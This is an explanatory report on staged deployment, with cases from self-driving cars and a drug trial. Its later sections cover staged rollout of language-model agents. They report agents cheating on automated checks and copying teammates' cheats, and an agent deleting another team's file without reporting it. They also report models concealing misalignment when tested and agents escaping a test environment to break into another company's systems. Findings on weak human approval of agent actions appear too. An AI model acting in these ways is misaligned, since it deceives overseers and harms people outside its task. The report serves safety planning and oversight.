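Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no mishap. If x is close to 1, the fault appears so rarely that it will probably stay hidden in the planned operation too. If x is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have appeared already. The worst value is therefore in between. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, it is about 0.69, and the chance of no mishap is about 0.94. Such a fault had a 69 percent chance of staying hidden so far, but it has only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden for five more periods.

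Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence needed for various levels of assurance:

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | P for 90% assurance | P for 95% assurance | P for 99% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who wants to be 95 percent sure of no mishap needs a prior confidence of 0.82 to double the total operation, and 0.92 to add five times as much operation as before. Adding a hundred times as much requires 0.95, so the clean record contributes almost nothing. If the prior confidence P is zero, the formula reduces to x^k, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a clean record alone gives no assurance in the worst case.

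Under the formula, the first stage is the hardest because T is zero before operation begins, and so is any multiple of it. The only guarantee at that point is that the chance of no mishap is at least P. A team with a prior confidence of 0.82 can't promise a 95 percent chance of no mishap on its first unsupervised run, however short, because the fault could appear on the first trip.

A team can collect that first record under supervision. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test self-driving cars with a trained operator at the wheel, and can work out after each takeover what the car would have done alone. If the team counts every crash that the operator prevented as a mishap, it can collect evidence about the car's own driving without letting those crashes happen. This works only if the operator is attentive and the team is right about what the car would have done.

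### Where prior confidence comes from

P has to be estimated before deployment, from testing, simulation, engineering knowledge and the records of similar systems. P is easy to overestimate, and Bishop and colleagues give two examples from expensive, carefully checked projects. The Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

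A high probability of no faults is plausible only for something simple, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close. For a complete self-driving car, Bishop and colleagues suggest using the probability that the failure rate is below some very small limit. Over a short period, a rate that low is almost equivalent to having no faults, so the same table applies approximately. Over a long period, the method can't support a failure rate lower than the assumed limit. If that limit is 1 in 1,000, the method will still predict failures at that rate after a billion trips without a failure. The developer then needs new evidence from another source, such as further simulation, to justify a lower limit.

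### Why growth shortens the horizon

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as a number of trips, so a growing fleet uses it up sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet grows in proportion to time and its total operation in proportion to time squared. With k = 5, the horizon ends when total operation is six times what it is now, which happens when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age. A one-year-old fleet would therefore reach the end of the horizon in about 1.45 years, whereas a fleet of constant size would take five.

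A sudden expansion has a larger effect. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles work in a restricted place such as a mine for two years. With k = 5, they could continue for another ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, this horizon falls to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

In another example, which involves test cars on public roads, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 percent chance of no mishap at each step, which allows k = 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. (The paper gives the chance of a mishap in the second month as "at most 90%"; this should be 10 percent.) The cars have then completed 13 vehicle-months, so the horizon is another 39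 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months of driving for nine cars.

The 10 percent limit applies to each decision separately. Over the whole programme, the chance of a mishap may be as high as about 20 percent, because that is the chance that the cars are worse than the assessor believes. Expanding slowly limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody stops the fleet, though it does not make a faulty car safer per kilometre.

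### When the calculation applies

Strigini (2025), replying in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to critics of Kalra and Paddock's work, points out that their argument assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. A company that updates its software every few weeks starts a new record each time unless it can show that the update made nothing worse. Bishop and colleagues think the assumption suits machines in factories and mines, whose owners avoid changing safety-critical parts. It holds for today's self-driving cars only between updates.

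Past trips must also resemble future ones, as with the records used to judge a simulator. This is hard early on, because a single test car cannot visit every district where the future fleet will work.

The trials must be independent. Trips by 1,000 cars with identical software are separate tests of that software only if the cars meet unrelated situations. If they all drive through the same mild week, they test it in only one week's weather. A shared fault may also appear in all the cars at once, and the same is true of copies of an AI agent.

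Finally, any harm from one stage must have time to become apparent before the next begins. A collision is obvious at once, but a drug may damage the liver over months. If a company expands while such harm is still developing, it is relying on a safety record that doesn't yet include that harm.

A single mishap caused by a fault removes the basis of the claim, because P, the probability of no fault, falls to zero and there is no longer a horizon. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. A car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 0.1 percent chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident there is strong evidence that it does not meet the target. Later, even an acceptable car will have accidents. Its chance of at least one is about 10 percent after 10 million kilometres and 50 percent after 70 million. The method is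 no longer suitable at that stage, and the company eventually has to count accidents to show that its accident rate is low.

Continuing with the old record after repairing a fault is risky, because that record describes the system as it was before the repair. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may just move the failure rate up and down without lasting improvement.

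### Reusing evidence after a change

When operating conditions change, companies usually either keep all their old evidence or discard it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it a company can keep. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short stretch of traffic events.

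The calculation assumes that the assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season, that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that the rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The second belief draws on data about driving conditions, since 14 percent of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9 percent of summer scenarios. As before, the method finds the least favourable probabilities that fit these beliefs.

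The paper gives a confidence of 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter record. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 0.899. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10 percent doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

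These confidence figures seem too high for a worst case. Suppose the summer failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.8 and just over 1 in 1,000 with probability 0.2, which fits the stated beliefs. The chance of 200 clean scenarios is then 0.98 at the lower rate and 0.82 at the higher one, and the updated confidence is 0.83 instead of 0.844. Anyone using the method would therefore need to recalculate the figures. The general pattern, a modest gain that levels off, should still hold.

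The example changes only the season, not the car. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for later work, although updates are often the changes that matter most to a developer.

### The TGN1412 drug trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues treated the six men and reported their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

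The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given 10 minutes apart. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the last of the six men given the drug received it at 9 a.m. The men developed severe headaches or back pain about an hour after their infusions, and the earliest symptoms took 50 minutes to appear, so nearly all of them had received the drug before anyone could have felt ill. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, two after long periods on organ support.

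The trial was planned in stages, with 32 people in groups of eight and staggered infusions within each group. But the team chose the 10-minute interval between infusions for practical reasons, without regard to how long a reaction would take to appear. The protocol also called for sending blood samples to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, so the results came too late to help the doctors as the men's condition worsened.

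The Royal Statistical Society found that an expert opinion submitted for the trial had mentioned the risk of a dangerous release of cytokines, the signalling molecules of the immune system. The opinion rated the risk as low but said it could not be ruled out. Neither the medical assessor at the British drug regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the timing of the infusions. The review *TGN1412* adds that tests on primates had shown a slight release of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that the method of calculating the starting dose from animal data proved dangerously wrong.

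The trial began with no past operation in humans, so its confidence horizon depended entirely on prior confidence from animal studies. Waiting longer between doses would not have made that confidence more accurate. But if the team had given the drug to one man and waited a day, one man would have become critically ill instead of six.

The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff to recommend changes. The group advised giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before giving more, according to CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* records that the European Medicines Agency later adopted the group's 22 recommendations.

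The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and to state how long safety-related laboratory results would take. It also advised against using healthy volunteers when the risk was high, and wanted trials with even a remote chance of a cytokine reaction to take place only in hospitals with full specialist care. These rules limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, but a small trial still proves little about rare reactions. If six people take a drug without a reaction, the true reaction rate could, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as 39 percent. (The 3/n rule gives 50 percent, because it is accurate only for longer records.)

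### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is one of the largest examples of staged deployment. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. In July 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego and Tampa. In September, Waymo began admitting people in both cities who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it opened the service there to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

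By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. That is 95 percent fewer, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it can't be used to answer their question, because they assumed one unchanged system with no deaths, while Waymo combines the miles of many software versions. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. At over 4 million miles a week, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, while Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years.

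The comparison adjusts for which parts of a city the cars drive in, but not for the time of day. It covers five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. By November, Waymo operated in 15 cities, including Denver. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to compare. The record is therefore strong evidence about driving on city streets in mild weather, but much weaker evidence about other conditions.

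The importance of this soon became clear on freeways, where some Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the cars had passed ramp-closure signs. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that they all had the same flaw.

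Waymo kept expanding. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was adding all of this territory within a week. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

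California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto, the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective actions. Waymo said the incidents near the Route 101 site caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped its freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California.

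Staging did some good here. The regulator acted on warning signs before anyone was hurt, and it could stop freeway driving while the better-tested city service continued. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes two further recalls that month, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where a person directs traffic. Repair was the weak point, as the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

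Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update.

Under the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 error-free encounters with road closures to show with 95 percent confidence that the repaired software mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. All of those encounters would have to come after the last relevant change to the software. Millions of miles on open road would not count towards that number. Closed courses and simulation could supply many of the encounters if they are realistic enough.

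### Planning the stages

A hospital that wants delivery robots to work without an attendant could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a mishap, including events that could easily have caused harm, such as entering a closed corridor.
2. Collect the first record with an attendant beside each robot, and count every necessary intervention as a mishap.
3. Choose the size of the next stage from the prior confidence and the record so far.
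4. Run the stage, then wait until any harm from it has had time to show.
5. Stop all robots with the same software if a mishap occurs.
6. Let someone who does not benefit from expansion decide whether to start the next stage.
7. After a mishap or an important change to the software, begin a new record.

The size of a stage depends heavily on prior confidence. Suppose the robots have made 1,000 supervised trips without a mishap, and the hospital wants a 95 percent chance of no mishap in each stage:

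| Prior confidence | Trips in stage 1 | Trips in stage 2 | Trips in stage 3 | Highest chance of a mishap over all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 240 | 288 | 50% |
| 0.82 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 18% |
| 0.92 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 | 8% |

The hospital also needs to limit how many robots run at the same time. The confidence horizon limits the chance that anything goes wrong, but not how much goes wrong at once. All six men given TGN1412 reacted to it, and a software fault can similarly affect every robot in the building in the same minute. The hospital should therefore never run more robots than it could cope with if they all failed together. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, a smaller stage is not enough, and the hospital has to rely on prior confidence or on a fallback that prevents the harm.

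The waiting time should be long enough for the slowest serious harm planners can foresee to appear, and for staff to notice it, report it and analyse the results. Operation does not count as clean until this time has passed. If the number of robots doubles every month and a harm takes three months to show, only about an eighth of all operation so far is old enough to count. Steady expansion can then look well supported when most of the evidence is still missing.

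The planners should write the stopping rule before the first stage, while there are no customers whom a stop would disappoint. It should say which events stop the robots, who can stop them, and what the robots do when told to stop. Staff also need to act quickly. If a group of hospitals has 1,000 robots that each make 10 trips an hour, and the staff take two hours to recognise a fault and stop them, the robots will make another 20,000 trips with the fault.

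Outside approval helps only if the outsiders examine the right details. A regulator and an ethics committee both approved the TGN1412 trial without questioning the 10-minute interval. Whoever approves a new stage should therefore have to record why the stage is this size and why the wait is long enough. The same applies to restarting after a stop. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the freeway restriction in California will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Someone therefore has to decide what evidence would show that the problems have been corrected. Earlier repairs did not last, so a company's statement that it has updated the software should not be enough.

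## Planning the first deployment of a new AI agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as an email account, a file system or a command line. A company can plan to introduce one into its office in stages, as a hospital would with delivery robots, but it has to allow for several differences between agents and robots.

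### How a language-model agent differs from a robot

A language-model agent is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it knows before its first task that people need their backups and don't want strangers to read their salaries. Its cold-start problem is mostly that it lacks local facts and doesn't know what the user has authorised. For example, it can't tell that a folder called "old" in a particular office holds the only copy of a contract. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to cancel a job. The agent chose the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it.

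Unlike a heater's dial, which has a limited range of settings, a command line accepts any program the agent can write, so nobody can list the agent's possible actions. Designers also have no useful measure of how close a new command is to a familiar one, since one extra character can make a command that deletes a temporary folder delete everything. They therefore can't start with commands known to be safe and gradually allow similar ones. It is more practical to control which files, accounts and addresses any command can reach.

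Every copy of the agent runs the same model, so a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Copies can also pass bad habits to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. When agents knew that passing work would be accepted and had no teammates' work to look at, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated afterwards.

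The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents were given an empty record of teammates' work, 70 percent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. An office that runs several copies should therefore keep them from reading each other's work during the pilot. If one copy cheats, staff should remove its work from any shared folder and restart the copies that read it, because marking the work as rejected is not enough.

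Developers also replace models quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. An office agent may have a different model within months, whereas a pump may run unchanged for six years.

An agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that models able to recognise a test may understate their harmful capabilities or conceal misalignment. A pilot that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety if the agent can tell that it is in a pilot. The company can reduce this problem by using real tasks and accounts, and by keeping the same logs and checks in later stages. It can't remove it entirely, because having a person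 approve every action is a sign to the agent that it is being watched.

### Withholding irreversible actions

Before giving the agent any access, the company should list the actions that nobody could undo. These include sending messages to outsiders, making payments, publishing documents and permanently deleting files. Anthropic blocks more than twenty kinds of action by default in Claude Code's automatic mode, including some that are easy to overlook, such as disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. The company should also stop the agent from disabling logs or changing its permissions, because doing so would make later mistakes harder to notice or undo.

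Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon someone notices it. If the office's recycling bin keeps files for 30 days, a deleted file that nobody looks for until the end of the quarter may be gone. The company should test which actions can be reversed by having staff restore a deleted file, an overwritten spreadsheet and a moved appointment, and recording how long each takes.

Withholding an action means giving the agent an account that cannot perform it. An instruction such as "never make a payment" is weaker because it works only if the model obeys. Permission to run a general programming language is much broader than it looks, since it lets the agent do nearly anything its account allows.

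The agent can still prepare an action that it is not allowed to carry out. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but cannot send it without the required approval.

### From reading to acting alone

The agent then gains permissions in stages. In this example, an office agent handles correspondence, appointments and invoices. The numbers are illustrative, so the company should choose its own before the agent starts.

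| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read selected folders and answer one team's questions | Staff check 300 answers in a row and find no serious error | It tries to open other folders or obeys an instruction hidden in a document |
| Proposing | Draft messages, appointments and invoice entries for a person to carry out | 300 drafts in a row would have done no harm if used unchanged | A draft would have caused serious harm |
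| Acting with approval | Carry out an action after a person approves it | 1,000 tasks without a mishap, and approvers catch 59 planted dangers in a row | It requests a dangerous action or tries to get round a refusal, or an approver misses a planted danger |
| Acting alone within reversible limits | File documents, move internal appointments and enter unpaid invoices, up to a daily limit | Before each increase in the limit, staff successfully undo a full day's work | It exceeds a limit, staff can't undo a change, or the model changes |

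When a fault in one copy of the agent leads to a demotion, every copy returns to an earlier stage, because the others probably share the fault. An agent demoted from the reading stage loses all access. Dangerous requests count as mishaps even if the approver refuses them. Only people carry out the irreversible actions, at every stage.

If 300 drafts in a row are harmless, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are harmful. That bound is far too weak to let the agent act alone, but it is reasonable for a stage in which a person still approves every action.

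An agent that can read confidential files and search the web could reveal a client's name in a search query, so during the reading stage it should have no way to send information outside the company.

Staff have to check the results themselves. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions with programming agents. They estimate that 23.4 percent of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of the tasks that agents marked complete after making edits, 57.8 percent had no such check in between. The unchecked work may have been correct, but an agent's claim that it has finished is poor evidence for promotion.

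### How this compares with published proposals

Bengio and colleagues propose a principle of "validated deployment", under which whoever deploys an agent decides how much autonomy to grant and under what conditions to expand or restrict it, and keeps reassessing the decision while the agent operates. They also want outside evaluators to test agents in realistic conditions. One of their examples is Amazon Web Services' "progressive autonomy deployment", which requires human oversight and automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

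The stages for the office agent follow the same principle but add numbers, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the deployer. Their report draws on the practices of many companies and on government guidance, but a practice can be common even if no one has shown that it reduces harm. They note that there are fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of an agent's life.

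In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to the evidence that currently supports them. A person sets an upper limit on what the agent may do. Within that limit, the system grants only the permissions that the organisation's policy allows, based on evidence that is still valid and relevant to present conditions. If the model, its tools or its surroundings change, the system re-examines the evidence that depended on them and may reduce the agent's permissions. New evidence can restore those permissions.

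Suppose somebody approves a trade, but new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit while the order waits in a queue. An ordinary system might still carry out the trade because the order was already approved. Shajari's system gives each set of permissions a version number, so it can detect that the approval is out of date and reject the order.

Shajari tested a trading version of the system against a simulated broker. The software refused actions by default, reduced and restored permissions as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software applies its rules in one field, but not that agents do less harm under it, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do. The system also relies on the evidence it is given, so if a company enters a careless pilot as proof of safety, the software will grant permissions on that basis.

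The whole sequence from reading to acting alone, with set evidence required for each promotion, is still a proposal. Researchers have tested some parts separately, including human approval, and the results for human approval are discouraging.

### How carefully people approve requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project with the agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

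The testers refused the dangerous commands only 13.6 percent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The classifier caught 937 of the commands and the testers caught 143, but the classifier had missed only 6 of those 143. Using both would have caught 943, so a person who approves requests out of habit adds very little to an automatic check.

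People might be more careful in their own office than in a test environment where they have nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automatic mode. But the difference is so large that a company should test its own approvers before relying on them.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that, when it missed an action, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite its history.

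Poor approval can make a pilot look safer than it is. Suppose the office agent makes five dangerous requests in 1,000 tasks and its approvers catch 13.6 percent of such requests. The chance that they approve all five is 0.864⁵, or about 48 percent, and the company would then record no mishaps unless the damage showed up later. Somebody other than the approvers should therefore examine the logs and results before the company promotes the agent.

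Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. The gap may exist only because plans need more changes, but plans also show the person more clearly where the work is heading. An office could have a person approve the plan for each task and use an automatic check to compare every action with it.

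Users also promote agents informally. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users granted it more autonomy as they gained experience. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rules letting certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed an entire programming language. If the office wants promotion to depend on evidence, it has to stop individual employees from changing these settings.

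### How far a clean pilot goes

Suppose the office agent completes its 1,000 tasks with approval, and a careful review of the logs finds no mishap. If the company's prior confidence was 0.9, the confidence-horizon formula gives a chance of about 94 percent that the next 5,000 tasks will also be free of mishaps.

Ten copies of an agent that each do 100 tasks a day will complete 5,000 tasks in five days. A thousand copies working around the clock at the same rate will finish in 72 minutes. A robotaxi company has to build every additional car, but an office can start another 990 copies of an agent in an afternoon.

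If staff take two hours to notice a fault and stop the agent, a thousand copies will do about 8,300 tasks with the fault, which is more than the pilot supported, whereas ten copies would do about 83.

Harm that takes time to notice limits the number of copies even further. Suppose the agent enters invoices and the accountant doesn't find wrong entries until the end of the month. Ten copies would do 30,000 tasks in 30 days, six times as many as the pilot supported, before the accountant finished the first full check. One copy would do 3,000. The company can run a single copy for the first month or have the accountant check the invoices every week.

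With one copy, the pilot takes 10 days and the accountant's check may take another 30. If the developer replaces the model after four months, the company will have spent a third of that time collecting its first usable record.

### Whether a record carries over to a new model

It is risky for a company to assume that a new model will behave like an older one from the same developer, as Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, show. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and every variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

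| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are from the same maker and generation, and their dates in the tracker are six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Astra and Sol behaved much more alike, but a customer could not have known that without testing both.

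The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these percentages do not predict how often an agent will cheat in ordinary office work. The percentages are also averages, so 8 percent could mean that a model cheats every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others.

The count of clean tasks should therefore start again when the model changes, but the company doesn't have to repeat every test. It can keep its results on how well approvers caught planted dangers, whether staff could undo the agent's work and how quickly they could stop it, because these concern the office rather than the model. The company can also run the new model on the pilot's recorded tasks in a copy of the office's files. That may reveal faults within hours, although a recording can't show how a colleague would have replied to a different email.

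After these checks, the new model could start at the proposing stage. The company needs to know when the model changes, so it should require a fixed version in its contract or ask the developer for notice. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers announce significant changes, including further training. A new tool, a rewritten prompt or a growing memory can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

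### Resting the assurance on a limit

The calculation for the pilot depends heavily on the prior confidence of 0.9. If the company lowers it to 0.5, the guaranteed chance of no mishap in the next 5,000 tasks falls from 94 to about 65 percent.

A value of 0.9 is hard to justify for a language-model agent. Nobody can inspect every situation it might meet, and even the best model in Gray Swan's table cheated in some runs. An agent that had mishaps in 0.8 percent of ordinary tasks would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of completing a 1,000-task pilot without one. A clean pilot would therefore rule out a fault that common, but a fault that appears once in several thousand tasks could easily remain.

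A company can more easily justify high confidence in a simple limit, such as "this account cannot send email outside the company". A tester can log in with the agent's account, try to send an outside email through every available tool, and confirm that each attempt fails. The mail server enforces the rule whatever the model does, so the company doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour.

Under the confidence-horizon formula, the chance of no mishap never falls below the prior confidence, however many tasks follow. If the company is 99 percent sure that the limit has no gap, the chance that the agent never sends an outside email is at least 99 percent, whether it performs 5,000 tasks or 5 million. This holds only while the mail server and its settings stay the same. Changing the model does not automatically invalidate the evidence.

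The limit does not prevent every kind of harm. For example, the agent could still enter a wrong bank account number on an invoice that an employee later pays. The company needs a separate check for this, such as requiring a person to confirm any new account number with the supplier by phone.

Limits should also apply to all copies of the agent together. If each copy may approve ten $50 refunds a day, one copy can give away at most $500 a day, but a thousand copies can give away $500,000. A shared limit of $2,000 a day caps the total loss at that amount, even if every copy makes mistakes.

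A capable agent may find a gap that an ordinary tester would miss, so the testers should include people and other agents who deliberately look for ways round the limit. They should repeat the test for each new model. The controls must also be outside the agent's reach. Bengio and colleagues recommend shutdown controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with.

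### What developers' limited releases show

Anthropic released its automatic mode in stages. It began as a preview for customers on one business plan in March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, it became the default for new sessions on several plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. Between the preview and the August change, Anthropic ran the study with paid testers and had outside specialists attack the classifier.

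The specialists' attacks initially got past the classifier 12 percent of the time. After Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting, the rate fell to 7 percent, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, which is a simple form of demotion. But the person who then reviews the agent's actions may approve them out of habit. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

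A developer's own employees usually use a new agent before any customer does. This internal use is already deployment, because the agent works with real files, accounts and networks. At Anthropic, a classifier stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. It also stopped commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

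OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and at least one had effects outside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It then restored limited access.

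Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model in a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after access was restored. This is a real example of demoting an agent and then promoting it again, but a rerun of known failures is weak evidence about new ones, and a few weeks is a short record. OpenAI sees the episode as support for learning through limited deployment. Because earlier tests had missed the original failures, it is also a reason to block an agent from taking irreversible actions, starting with its first internal user.

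Even a test can have consequences outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A developer should therefore set the first permission limits before an agent's first test with tools, and have someone outside the project check that the limits work.

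## The dispute over learning by deploying powerful AI

OpenAI saw the misbehavior of its long-running model inside the company as support for learning through limited deployment. Researchers disagree about whether this method can make much more powerful AI safe. OpenAI has long argued for releasing systems early and correcting them as problems appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect this approach to fail at the step that matters most. David Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof of safety before a system operates at all.

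### Releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, defended it in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from each system before they release a stronger one. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

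*How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) states the assumption behind learning by deployment. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, so it treated weak systems with great caution and at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of improvements. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

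The method works only if each step can do limited harm, the harm appears before the next step, and somebody can undo it. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice meets these conditions, but other releases may not. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a harm takes six months to appear and the developer releases a new model every two months, three more models will be out by the time anyone notices.

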